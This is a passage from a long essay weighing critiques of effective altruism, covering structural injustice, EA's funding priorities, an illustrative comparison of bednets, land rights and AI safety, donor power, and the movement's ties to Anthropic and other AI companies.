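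That works well enough if nobody can identify the victims, as when a monopoly has overcharged millions of customers by a few pence each. If the victims can be identified, such as the residents of a particular valley, the money should go to them. For most of EA's audience the matter is less clear. Crary would presumably say that a nurse in Leeds who gives away a tenth of her salary also benefits from an unjust world economy. But the nurse shares that debt with hundreds of millions of others and can't tell from it where to send her money, so giving to the poorest people in the world seems reasonable.

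### What an impartial view can miss

Most structural critics say that EA neglects the institutions that cause suffering because it prefers simple projects with quick, measurable results. Effective altruists can take this as friendly advice, and promise to measure more things over a longer period. Crary wants to rule out that response. She argues that the preference for simple projects comes from a mistake about morality, which better measurement can't correct. Her argument has roughly these steps:

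1. To judge a social arrangement, or a movement against it, people have to recognise the injustices in it.
2. Many injustices are visible only to someone who knows their history and has learned to see why they matter, often from those who suffer them.
3. EA's method tells people to set aside every particular point of view and compare amounts of wellbeing.
4. So people who rely on the method will miss many injustices, and can't properly judge the movements that fight them.

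Suppose two villages have the same incomes and the same rates of illness, but the first lost its farmland to drought and the second lost it to a company with forged deeds. Both villages will get the same score on a survey of wellbeing. But the company owes the second village its land, and would still owe it if someone else gave the village an equal sum in charity.

For the second premise, Crary draws on G.E.M. Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, philosophers at Oxford during and after the Second World War. They resisted the idea that feelings and upbringing always distort our view of things, and held that people sometimes need a trained sensibility to notice things such as cruelty or humiliation. Crary adds that feminist, anti-racist and anti-colonial writers have often found that a supposedly neutral view was the view of an elite.

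Foot also held that benevolence is one aim within morality, alongside others such as giving people what is rightfully theirs. Crary concludes that the phrase "the most good" is confused. If justice requires the company to return the land, then returning it is the right result, not a slightly worse one accepted out of respect for justice. Liberties' *Money, Justice, and Effective Altruism* traces the difficulty of fitting justice into a theory about good outcomes back to John Stuart Mill, himself a utilitarian.

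Defenders of EA often take this criticism to be that impartial morality asks too much of people with lives of their own. In *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher at Oxford, calls the insistence that morality is first-personal "an obsessive theme" among the critics. Crary says her charge is instead that the impartial view leaves people unable to see what matters, however much they are willing to sacrifice.

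### Can effective altruists assess political change?

Effective altruists usually reply that they can assess political action like anything else. The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer, for example, argue that EA should take coordinated political action seriously and learn from history and social theory how to judge its effects. Srinivasan agrees with the principle. Because EA is committed to whatever does the most good, it might turn out to support an anti-capitalist revolution, and it could count justice or self-determination among the goods. She notes that Friedrich Engels in effect earned to give, since he worked at a Manchester mill to support Karl Marx.

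Srinivasan doubts that EA's calculations would be any use for radical political change. MacAskill once helped an Oxford student decide whether to go into politics. He estimated that ambitious students on her course had a one in thirty chance of becoming a member of parliament, looked at the resources an average member controls, and valued her attempt at £8 million. Nobody could do the same for a would-be revolutionary, because it would mean putting a probability and a value on a society unlike any we know. Srinivasan thinks that the more political a problem is, the less EA can add to ordinary good sense.

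Chappell replies that your total evidence either suggests that working for systemic change is a better bet than some safer way of helping, or it doesn't. If it does, EA implies that you should work for systemic change, and if it doesn't, you have no grounds for thinking it the better option. He adds that evidence need not come from controlled trials. Someone who thinks the civil rights movement greatly improved America can cite that as a reason to expect a lot from similar activism today. The estimates will be rough, but so are those effective altruists already make of the value of humanity's whole future, and he asks why the harms of racism should be impossible to estimate if the harms of extinction are not.

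Crary had already rejected this kind of reply in her 2023 essay. Anti-racist, feminist and Indigenous rights movements protest against particular histories of violence, for which nobody has made amends. She argues that an abstract method can't grasp such wrongs and may even strengthen them, because oppression works partly by hiding the suffering of particular groups. In 2021 she also argued that political movements try to change what a society accepts as right, so their effects don't simply follow causal laws.

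Crary's third premise seems to use "impartiality" in two senses: giving everyone's interests equal weight, and knowing nothing in particular about anyone. EA requires only the first. A judge with no stake in a land dispute can still read the deeds and listen to the families who lost their homes, and we normally think that having no stake makes her better at it. A charity evaluator could do the same, or could hire people from the village. Crary's point about causal laws doesn't rule this out, because activists constantly judge which campaign is more likely to succeed without relying on laws of politics.

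But Chappell's dilemma also wrongly assumes that anyone who puts justice first must think it the better bet. The thief who returns a wallet has a reason to do so that doesn't depend on whether this is the best use of the money.

In *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, the political philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes a "thin" version of EA from a "thick" one. The thin version is only the claim that careful study of evidence can produce good general advice about how to have a positive impact, which fits with many moral theories. The thick version adds that value is largely a matter of wellbeing, and that people should always maximise the total.

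Defenders of the thick version could count repaid debts as one more good to maximise, but that might imply the thief should keep the wallet if he could use the money to make two other thieves repay what they owe. Someone who holds the thin version can accept the debt as a limit on what people may do with their money, and look for the most effective way to help within that limit. Crary has a good case against the thick version, towards which much of the movement leans. But she hasn't shown that a thoughtful person who accepts the thin one would be unable to recognise an injustice or assess a movement that opposes it.

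### What the movement funds

An organisation can accept that political change matters and still neglect it. Crary's main example is Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates charities by EA principles. Of the eight farmed-animal charities it recommended in 2019, six worked mainly on improving conditions within industrial farming, and only two, including the Good Food Institute, aimed more at changing the system. The evaluator explained that it was more confident about the short-term effects of welfare reforms. Crary thinks this disadvantages groups whose results are harder to count, such as vegan organisations in Black and Brown neighbourhoods that work through churches and local markets. She accepts that welfare reforms reduce pain and might even hasten the end of factory farming, but thinks they might also help it survive.

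The worry that effective altruism insists on measurable results was reasonable for charity ratings in 2019, but it is harder to apply to the movement's biggest funder today. Coefficient Giving made roughly $840 million in grants in 2025, by Jacob Davis's count in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). Nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development. A funder that insisted on measurable results would not give most of its money to long-term and existential risk.

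Effective altruists also work on policy. Srinivasan reports that by 2015 some were campaigning on factory farming and immigration reform. Today some of the AI money funds work on laws and regulation. MacAskill wrote in 2022 that solving climate change requires "companies like Shell to go out of business". Crary calls his talk of systemic change "empty rhetoric", because the remedy he recommends is donating to effective non-profits. That is a little harsh, since non-profits can campaign against oil companies, but nearly all of effective altruists' policy work goes through existing institutions.

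EA's spending on AI invites a better objection than the one about measurement. A funder willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on a danger nobody can measure can't refuse to fund land reform because its results are uncertain. Srinivasan raised this worry after effective altruists met at Google's headquarters in 2015 and, by one reporter's account, spent much of the conference on existential risk. When the numbers are very uncertain, she argued, people can use a model "to tell us exactly what we want to hear". The conclusion that the world's biggest problem is about computers is at least convenient for people who work with them.

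Effective altruists can reply that AI threatens everyone and that few people work on it, which would be good reasons to prioritize it no matter who gave them. Chappell says he fully expects large EA funders to support systemic change if shown compelling evidence for it. He may be right, but funders have to look for that evidence first, and EA has looked much harder at AI than at land reform.

### Does effective altruism help to keep people poor?

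The claim about effect is the most serious of the three, because it implies that EA does harm by its own standards. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Poverty persists largely because of political and economic institutions.
2. EA relieves suffering without challenging those institutions.
3. In doing so, it draws money and talent away from movements that do challenge them, and lets the rich feel that they are already doing their part.
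4. So EA helps to keep people poor.

Srinivasan blames debt, war, imperialism, exploitation of labour and the rules of international trade, among other things, and calls EA a conservative movement that leaves them as they are. *Ineffective Altruism* (Malik 2023) similarly says that effective altruists tend to treat symptoms. The complaint is much older than EA. *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem* (Lechterman 2020) introduces it as one that critics often make against private charity in general.

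Some critics say effective altruism flatters the rich. Crary quotes Singer's description of Bill Gates and Warren Buffett as "the greatest effective altruists in human history". In 2023 she wrote that longtermism invites its donors to see themselves as saviours of the world when they are complicit in its injustices. In *This House Believes that Modern Philanthropy is a Tool for Reputation Laundering* (2026), she extends the charge to AI companies. She argues that if AGI will decide humanity's fate, then building it, or making it safe, looks so noble that the industry's present harms hardly seem to count. The legal scholar and economist Neil Buchanan is blunter in *The Effective Altruism Fig Leaf Never Truly Covered the Shame Underneath* (2022), where he treats EA as a case of very rich people paying others to tell them what they love to hear.

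There are good reasons to accept the first premise. Schliesser points to South Korea, which was very poor half a century ago and became rich within a generation. He is fairly confident that foreign charity was not an important cause, and he thinks the same is true for many of the billions of people who have left extreme poverty since.

But critics who agree that institutions matter disagree about which ones to build, so a donor who accepts that institutions matter still doesn't know whom to fund. Crary blames capitalism, while Schliesser admires the nineteenth-century reformers who followed Jeremy Bentham and campaigned for free trade and secure property rights, along with education and representative government.

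Wenar's own proposal for reform shows how hard the choice can be. Someone who seizes a country by force can usually sell its oil or minerals abroad, so people who buy petrol or phones pay for stolen goods. Wenar calls this rule "might makes right" and wants citizens of rich countries to use their own laws to end it. In a comment on Schliesser's post, the political theorist Chris Armstrong objected that Wenar fails to engage with extensive research on what trade sanctions do to the poor. Schliesser agreed that, judged by its consequences, the proposal wasn't very helpful. Even when a reform addresses a root cause, someone still has to find out whether it would help, which is the same test effective altruists apply to charities.

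South Korea's history also doesn't show what one more donation would achieve. Good institutions may have done a thousand times more than charity for the world's poor, but a donor with $50,000 can't reproduce that history in another country. The donor needs to know how much the money would improve a movement's chances, and it might be very little.

The third premise depends on facts that nobody in this dispute has measured. Wenar argues that aid predictably creates careers for aid workers, and that it distorts local incentives and the local balance of power. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied that side effects and uncertainty aren't reason enough to stop helping, especially when critics offer no workable alternative. Schliesser thinks there are alternatives, but is willing to assume that GiveWell does more good than harm. He is less sure about the wider movement, partly because the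 high-paying jobs it once recommended may harm the poor.

The critics had a point about jobs in banking. MacAskill used to argue that the harm a banker does makes no moral difference, because someone else would have taken the job and done the same. He compared the philanthropic banker to Oskar Schindler, who made munitions for the Nazis to save Jews. Malik notes that similar reasoning could excuse Bankman-Fried, since another fraudster might have given less to charity. But better evidence about consequences later led 80,000 Hours to back away from the argument and give advice less favourable to finance. Srinivasan explains that there is good economic reason to think that an extra person who goes into banking does increase the number of bankers.

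Chappell defends billionaire philanthropy by arguing that people can consistently try to make society more equal and, until that succeeds, encourage the very rich to spend their money well. If billionaires' philanthropy did more harm than good, he says, then under EA's principles they should do something else with the money, such as giving it to the US Treasury, though he doubts that many people believe this would be best. He answers the charge that EA provides "moral cover" by arguing that denouncing EA gives cover to comfortable people who would rather not give. By his reasoning, at about $5,000 per life saved, anyone who talks one person out of donating $50,000 a year is responsible for about ten deaths a year.

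That figure is sobering, and it is far better supported than the claim that EA weakens reform. But if admiration for generous billionaires delayed debt relief or a wealth tax by even a year, the harm might be much greater than the loss of ten lives. Chappell reasonably says that philosophers have no special expertise in predicting such effects. This is also true of Crary, who asserts them with great confidence.

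In another reply, this time to a volume of critical essays that Crary co-edited, Chappell compares the contributors to the candlemakers in Frédéric Bastiat's satire, who complain about competition from the sun. He argues that many of them are activists who have found it harder to get grants. That may explain some of their anger, but an activist who loses a grant can still be right that the funder was measuring the wrong thing.

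Whether EA's message flatters the rich also depends on what it is compared with. Singer's 1972 argument implies that buying a second pair of shoes may be as bad as walking past a drowning child. MacAskill's book presents giving as an attractive bargain, suggests starting with 10% of one's income, and allows a "cushy lifestyle" to people who give a lot. Srinivasan is right that the newer message is much easier on its readers. But 10% is still more than most rich people give, and a message that people can bear to hear may well raise more money for the poor.

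### Bednets, land rights or AI safety

Suppose a donor is considering three uses for $50,000. A malaria charity would spend it on bednets. A land-rights movement is trying to stop a mining company from evicting 20,000 people, and a research group wants to make advanced AI safer. The movement and the numbers for it below are imaginary.

| Option | What a typical effective altruist would say | What a structural critic would say |
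|---|---|---|
| Bednets | They save lives, and the evidence is strong. | They do some good, but families will still be too poor to buy their own. |
| Land rights | Fund it if the money improves the odds enough. | Support it because the land belongs to the people who live there, and let them decide how to use the money. |
| AI safety | It may be the best bet, above all if future generations count. | It is speculative, and suits donors who made their money in technology. |

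At Chappell's $5,000 per life, the bednets save ten people. That cost is fairly close to the one implied by Singer (2026), *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, which reports that donors have directed $1.4 billion to recommended charities and that this should save over 340,000 lives, or about $4,100 per life.

Suppose the $50,000 raises the land-rights movement's chance of stopping the eviction by one percentage point. On average, the gift then lets 200 people keep their homes. Srinivasan reports that MacAskill counts an average life saved as 36.5 years of healthy life, so the bednets are worth 365 such years. The gift to the movement would match that if keeping the land were worth about 1.8 healthy years to each of the 200 people, or roughly a month a year for twenty years. That seems quite plausible for people who would otherwise lose both home and livelihood.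 But if the gift improves the odds by only a hundredth of a percentage point, it protects two people on average, and the bednets do far more good.

The AI figure is just as sensitive. Suppose that doubling the $1.8 billion a year that funders expect to spend, for twenty years, would cut a 10% risk of extinction to 9.9%. Counting only people alive today, that would save eight million lives on average, at $4,500 each. The donor's $50,000 would then save about eleven lives, almost the same as if it were spent on bednets. If the risk is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimate, and falls by the same proportion, the donation would save less than half a life on average.

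A good part of the disagreement is about facts. An effective altruist should fund the movement if convinced that $50,000 would probably stop the eviction, and a structural critic who learned that the money would only pay for a few leaflets should reconsider. The two sides also disagree about whether bednets let governments neglect their duties and about how dangerous AI is. More research could narrow all of these disagreements, though probably not by much on AI.

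Suppose everyone agreed that the movement and the bednets would produce the same amount of wellbeing. Someone who cares only about wellbeing would have no reason to prefer either. Crary would still favor the movement, because the eviction would be an injustice and preventing it would protect more than the residents' health and income. This disagreement is about values, so more facts about mining or malaria would not settle it. Most people probably side with Crary, and the thin version of EA allows them to.

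The choice is harder if the movement would do only a tenth as much good. Funding it would then mean letting about nine more people die of malaria, most of them children. Crary accepts that it is often right simply to improve other people's welfare, but she rejects the idea of a common scale for comparing that with justice. Her view therefore gives little help to a donor who can't give the same money to both. Chappell can at least say what the donor gives up by choosing the movement, and a donor who still chooses it ought to know this.

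All of this assumes that the $50,000 is the donor's to give. If it came from shares in the mining company, and the company had already used forged deeds to clear a neighbouring valley, the donor would owe something to the people who used to live there. Chappell's more conciliatory version of EA would let the donor pay such debts before looking for the best charity. But the criteria of scale, solvability and neglectedness would not prompt the donor to ask where the money came from.

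## Donors, AI companies and the question of who decides

Much of the money for work on AI catastrophe comes from technology fortunes, and a growing share may soon come from people who got rich by building AI. Some critics object that a few wealthy donors can set humanity's priorities without answering to anyone. Others think the movement now depends too much on AI companies to oppose them.

### Where the money comes from

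Coefficient Giving remains the largest funder. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes including global health, animal welfare, the EA community and AI, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies the effects of algorithms on society, estimates that it spent $336 million on alignment research under its old name, Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving expects to give about three times that amount to AI safety in 2026 alone. Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation account for roughly $1.6 billion of the $1.8 billion that the field's main funders expect to give this year.

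A few individuals paid for much of the early work. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. According to Crary, the institute received $14 million from Elon Musk and, in 2021, $650 million from Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

The largest new source of funding is stock in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In November 2026 it sold shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each, and raised a record $81.3 billion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three pools of shares meant for charity. At the offering price, they were worth about $248 billion on paper.

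| Pool of shares | Value at $83 a share | Who controls it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic | The shares are in the fund, but it has no timetable for giving |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | $66 billion | Mainly the employees | Most must wait until spring 2027 to sell or give |
| The seven co-founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | The co-founders | Not legally binding |

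The figure for the fund comes from the S-1, the document Anthropic filed with American regulators before the sale. It lists 846.8 million shares. The employee figure is based on a TechCrunch estimate. About half of Anthropic's staff take part. The company adds three shares for each share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each share a newer employee pledges. In the S-1, the company calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

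Three months before the sale, Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) forecast that "well over $100 billion" would become available for philanthropy once OpenAI and Anthropic went public. The filing supports that forecast, since the first two pools from just one company come to about $136 billion, even without the founders' pledge.

Pirate Wires also expected the donors to rely on a small group of EA-aligned organisations, such as Coefficient Giving and Longview. This is much less certain, because Anthropic wholly owns the fund that holds half of the $136 billion. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the fund might make large donations to traditional non-profits or pay particular groups of people directly, and its main example is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund when EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves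 Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) appeared in October.

The employees' money is more likely to reach EA causes. Woo reports in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that many AI researchers have ties to the movement. But effective altruists also give to the poor and to animals, and plenty of Anthropic's 5,300 employees are not effective altruists. If a tenth of the $136 billion went to AI safety over twenty years, the field would gain about $700 million a year, a large increase on $1.8 billion but far less than the headline figure suggests.

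### Power without accountability

In *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and the Problem of Arbitrary Power*, the political theorist Gwilym David Blunt argues that the movement has paid too little attention to how such sums affect everyone else's freedom. He belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy (unrelated to the American party), which holds that people are unfree whenever someone has uncontrolled power over them, even if that person never uses it.

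To explain why, Blunt imagines a billionaire who knocks on your door and offers you a much better standard of living than you could otherwise reach. In return you must become his slave. He promises never to use his power except for your benefit, and he has a good reputation. Blunt would refuse, and he expects most people to agree with him. His argument then goes roughly like this:

1. People have a right to some meaningful control over institutions that profoundly affect their lives.
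2. If they enjoy that control only as long as a powerful person allows it, they have a privilege and no right.
3. Very large donors can affect people's lives profoundly, and those people have no way to hold them to account.
4. So society should put limits on such donors, even well-meaning ones, and even if the limits make them less effective.

Blunt's main example is the Gates Foundation, which has no formal connection to EA. It spends roughly $5 billion a year, about as much as Australia gives in foreign aid, and has helped decide which health problems the world works on. Blunt accepts that it does good work and that it prepared for a pandemic when many governments did not. He thinks it could plan so far ahead partly because it lacks the constraints that governments face, but people have often made the same case for efficient dictators.

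MacAskill and others do accept one constraint, that donors should not cause harm. Blunt compares this to the laws in the American South that forbade slave owners from excessive cruelty. Slaves had no standing to enforce those laws, so their protection depended on their owner's conscience.

The comparison with slavery is too strong for most of what donors do. A slave can't leave, but a health ministry can turn down a grant, and Dustin Moskovitz gains no power over a voter in Kansas by paying for AI research. The argument is stronger where people have no realistic alternative. If one foundation pays for most of a poor country's vaccines, its officials can't easily ignore the foundation's advice. In AI safety, researchers are the people most dependent on donors. Three funders provide nearly nine-tenths of the money, so someone whose ideas appeal to none of them will struggle to work on the problem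 full time.

Handing the decision to governments would not fully solve the problem either. Elected politicians answer to their own voters, who don't include malaria patients abroad or people born next century. But a donor who has chosen well for twenty years can still make a bad choice, and Blunt is right that at present nobody could do much about it. He favours reforms proposed by Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher with inside knowledge of the movement, including more democratic decisions within EA organisations, protection for whistleblowers, and internal checks and balances. The organisations had not adopted these reforms when he wrote, and even if they adopted all of them, they could still decide that AI comes first.

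Rao (2026) also argues in *EA Safety* that effective altruists are good at expressing doubt inside a model, for example by lowering a probability from 80% to 60%, but much worse at doubting the model itself, including its assumptions about what counts as valuable and who is entitled to set priorities. 80,000 Hours fits this description fairly well, since under the process Koehler described, one person made the final decision about its list. Nobody has to follow that list, though, so this way of reasoning matters more when a funder with a billion dollars a year to spend uses it.

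Blunt worries most about longtermism because it invokes a supreme emergency, as dictators do to justify getting rid of courts and elections. Someone who thinks extinction is close has a reason to see democratic procedure as a dangerous delay. So far, though, people who fear AI have mostly asked governments to do more, which means accepting the governments' authority to decide.

### Cover for the industry

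In her April 2026 talk, Crary argues that longtermism gives AI companies ideological cover by making the harm they do now look unimportant. AI billionaires fund the institutes that develop such ideas, and the institutes' standing at universities such as Oxford and Cambridge makes the ideas respectable, so that building AGI can pass for philanthropy.

Crary supports this with some good quotations. Musk has said of his businesses, "They are philanthropy." In 2022 he linked to Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", calling it "likely the most important paper ever written", and said MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* was a close match for his philosophy.

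These remarks show that a billionaire can use longtermism to flatter himself, but not that the philosophers designed it for that purpose or that it supports what he does with it. Bostrom concluded in that paper that safety matters far more than speed, so anyone who cites it to justify a race to build AGI has misread it. Crary also mentions that Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and would destroy rogue data centres by airstrike, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that these ideas provide cover for companies that own data centres.

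She also observes that since the start of Donald Trump's second term the industry's leaders have shifted from talk of doom towards "accelerationism", the view that faster AI progress is simply good. Companies that could drop the philosophy so easily probably never needed it much. Crary's claim is more convincing for the years when OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting their first researchers, since both presented themselves as safer builders of AGI than their rivals.

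She proposes resisting longtermism by keeping private money out of journalism, politics and education, and by protecting the parts of universities that study society through history and culture. The first proposal would restrict both Coefficient Giving and Musk, as she presumably intends.

### Too close to stop it

Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and is too open to handing the future to AI. He wants humanists to take the lead instead.

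The second charge concerns "handoverism", the belief that humanity should give an extremely powerful AI ultimate control over its future. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) describes this view as mainstream among effective altruists and influential inside AI companies, above all Anthropic. It cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of people in AI safety support handoverism. If that is roughly right, it is awkward for a movement that ranks loss of control as the world's most pressing problem. Supporters could reply that they fear losing control to an AI with bad goals but would welcome one with good goals. Even so, most of the public would want a say in which goals count as good.

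Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has rejected the idea that he or his company supports a handover. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer the opposite from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026) offers a less sinister explanation in *Being Against Handoverism*. He thinks most AI companies know that people don't want a handover, but have no better idea of what to do with superintelligence. Apart from not building it, he knows of no alternative that isn't at least as bad. If Mowshowitz is right, the companies are at fault for having no plan, and Williams still has good reason to want them to stop.

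*Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) goes much further, calling Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and EA a dangerous cult that is about to receive billions of dollars. Much of Torres's evidence concerns MacAskill's judgement and the movement's taste for luxury. In early 2022, for example, MacAskill tried to interest Musk in buying Twitter jointly with Bankman-Fried. The group that includes the Centre for Effective Altruism bought Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford, with a £17 million grant from Open Philanthropy.

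It is fair to criticise the house, given that effective altruists themselves explain what £17 million could do in Malawi. Blunt also sees it as a sign that arguments about effectiveness had eroded the movement's early frugality. But a movement can waste money on a house and still be right about AI. Williams's first charge rests on the movement's ties to AI companies, and even a movement with frugal leaders could depend on the companies it ought to criticise.

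### Which ties are on record

Some of the ties are financial. In 2017 Open Philanthropy agreed to give OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried were all early investors in Anthropic, according to Longterm Wiki. A spokesperson for Moskovitz and Cari Tuna said the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit from it.

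Other ties are personal. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and now works there. Joe Carlsmith, whose 2021 report provides much of the argument that people could lose control of AI, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, where he helps design Claude's character (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Amanda Askell, who also works on Claude's character, was the 67th person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge.

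Another tie is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which on paper has a large say in how the company is run. Its members have included Zach Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism; Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell; and Kanika Bahl, who runs a charity that GiveWell has long supported.

Dario Amodei's position is less clear. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes him as a key figure in the movement's early days who now denies any link to it. His co-founder Jared Kaplan recalls that, as doctoral students, they spent a car journey discussing how to investigate which charitable causes do the most good. Amodei may have changed his mind about the movement since then, and Anthropic, which has thousands of employees and a market value of over a trillion dollars, can't be characterized only by the opinions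 its founders held as students. Calling it "basically an EA organization" is an exaggeration, though it would have been less of one a few years ago.

None of these facts shows that anyone has softened a finding or refused a grant to protect Anthropic. But a conflict of interest is a problem even if nobody has done anything wrong, which is why a judge who owns shares in a company doesn't hear its case. Each $1 fall in Anthropic's share price takes about $1.6 billion off the value of the fund and the employee pledges, nearly as much as the field's main funders expect to spend on AI safety in all of 2026. A law that seriously slowed Anthropic down could therefore cost future charities more than it costs most of the people lobbying against it.

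*ea as a moloch nobody chose*, a post by a member of the movement on its own forum, describes a circle in which EA's ranking sent people into AI companies, the companies made them rich, and their donations now support organisations that evaluate those same companies. The post compares this to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the body meant to supervise it. This can happen without anyone intending it, because evaluators may know that next year's budget depends on money made at Anthropic even if the company never gives them instructions.

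Donors could weaken the connection by selling their shares early and giving evaluators enough money to last many years. For now, most Anthropic employees aren't allowed to sell.

### Have the warnings helped the companies?

Fear of AI has helped to create AI companies. Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 to build AGI for the benefit of all humanity. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees then founded Anthropic because they wanted a better approach, and in 2023 Musk started xAI "to build a good AGI". Each founder had a reason to think that somebody more careful should build AGI first, but every new company added another competitor.

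The warnings also don't seem to have frightened investors much. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the company less because it is a public benefit corporation, which has a legal purpose beyond profit. But Anthropic priced its shares above its marketed range of $70 to $78.

Anthropic has sometimes resisted regulation as well. A critic on LessWrong complained in *What is up with Anthropic's public communications?* that the company was warning about overregulation and had joined TechNet, an industry group that opposed the California safety bill SB 1047. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) discusses a leaked bill that the company had drafted. The bill would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz was unsure whether passing it would be better than passing no bill.

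Some evidence suggests that Anthropic is not trying only to please Washington. It has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. In June, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the company argued that the world should be able to slow or pause work on the most advanced AI. It has also been in a dispute with the Pentagon, and the Trump administration has attacked effective altruists for spreading doom.

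At the end of November, Amodei published a second essay on slowing AI development. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026), the essay sets out what legislation should contain and lists steps Anthropic has already taken on its own, including delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks. That is a real sacrifice for a company in a race, but the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

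So the warnings have hurt the companies somewhat, mainly in Washington, and have led to some voluntary restraint. There is much less evidence that they have slowed the race, and they helped to start it. This supports Williams's view that the movement has not stopped the industry, but the movement's closeness to the industry may not be the reason, since groups with no ties to AI companies haven't stopped it either.

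### The case for staying inside

Many effective altruists think they can do more good inside an AI company than outside it. If companies are going to build dangerous systems anyway, it seems better for the people training those systems to be worried about the danger. Carlsmith gives roughly this reason for joining Anthropic.

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) lists further points in the company's favour, then criticises it at length. Anthropic has probably led its competitors to improve some of their safety practices, and its commercial success gives it influence over policy. But CA23 thinks Anthropic's actual strategy is to race to the most capable AI it believes it can control, then pause and use its lead for safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month as things stand. If so, the argument for having careful people in front is weak, because they would have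 almost no time for that research.

Working inside an AI company also changes what people stand to lose. Carlsmith plans to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose their value, but he admits that some risk of distorted incentives remains. A commenter asked why he was taking shares at all, since his job might require him to conclude that a model was unsafe to release. The same question applies to anyone who judges the safety of a company's products and is paid partly in its shares.

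In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, with the votes of two directors who had ties to EA, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The board said he had not been consistently candid, and its official explanation did not mention AI safety. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. When employees and investors oppose them, directors have much less power over a company than they appear to.

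Employees may have more influence if they act together. In the summer of 2026, over 1,200 people at OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement urging the White House to slow their companies down. Many of them were about to become rich from their company shares, so it is hard to dismiss the statement as marketing. Asking the government to slow both companies was less risky for them than asking their own employer to stop alone, but it was also more sensible.

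Jacob Coxon, the researcher who publicly accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, gave up more by leaving Anthropic two months before he would have received his shares. Goertzel (2026) argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon was a long-standing believer in AI doom whose EA friends helped to orchestrate the publicity. If so, this counts against the idea that the movement protects Anthropic. Torres treats Anthropic as an arm of EA, while Goertzel describes effective altruists who enter AI companies and then attack them in public. The movement probably includes both supporters and critics of these companies.

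### The power that worries 80,000 Hours

Effective altruists can also point out that they take concentrated power seriously. 80,000 Hours ranks AI-enabled power grabs second on its list, and in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* MacAskill includes human power concentration among the neglected problems the movement should take on.

80,000 Hours' profile of the problem starts from the fact that rulers have always needed other people. A dictator depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey, and a company depends on workers, who can strike. If AI can do their jobs, a small group with enough computing power may no longer need anyone's cooperation. The danger is greater if AI speeds up its own development, because one company could then get far ahead of the rest.

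The profile describes several ways this could end democracy. A head of state or the chief executive of an AI company might deliberately seize power, for example with an AI-controlled military. Some people might become so rich that governments serve them or can no longer restrain them. The public might also lose the ability to understand what is happening and organise against it, either because powerful people interfere or because nobody is in charge of the process. 80,000 Hours thinks very few people are working on any of this.

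This is close to Blunt's worry and partly answers it. Effective altruists don't regard all power as a harmless tool for doing good. Some of their work, such as making companies reveal who has access to the most capable systems, would reduce the kind of uncontrolled power he objects to. The companies that build AI have far more of that power than the donors who pay for research on AI's dangers.

But the profile is about power that other people might abuse, while Blunt was asking about the movement's own power. The profile's warning about extreme wealth fits the founders and employees of AI companies fairly well, and EA organisations hope to receive large donations from them. An organisation that fears what such people could do to democracy should want to limit how much influence their donations can buy, including over its own list of the world's most pressing problems.

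## The charge that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm

Many researchers who worry about AI do not work on catastrophe at all. They study harms it does now, such as false accusations based on face recognition, or the treatment of the workers who filter chatbots' output. In this dispute their work goes by the name of AI ethics, and work on catastrophe by the name of AI safety. Several leading figures in AI ethics think AI safety makes their own job harder. Their complaint comes down to this:

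1. The attention and money available for dealing with AI's harms are limited.
2. Talk of catastrophe takes a large share of both.
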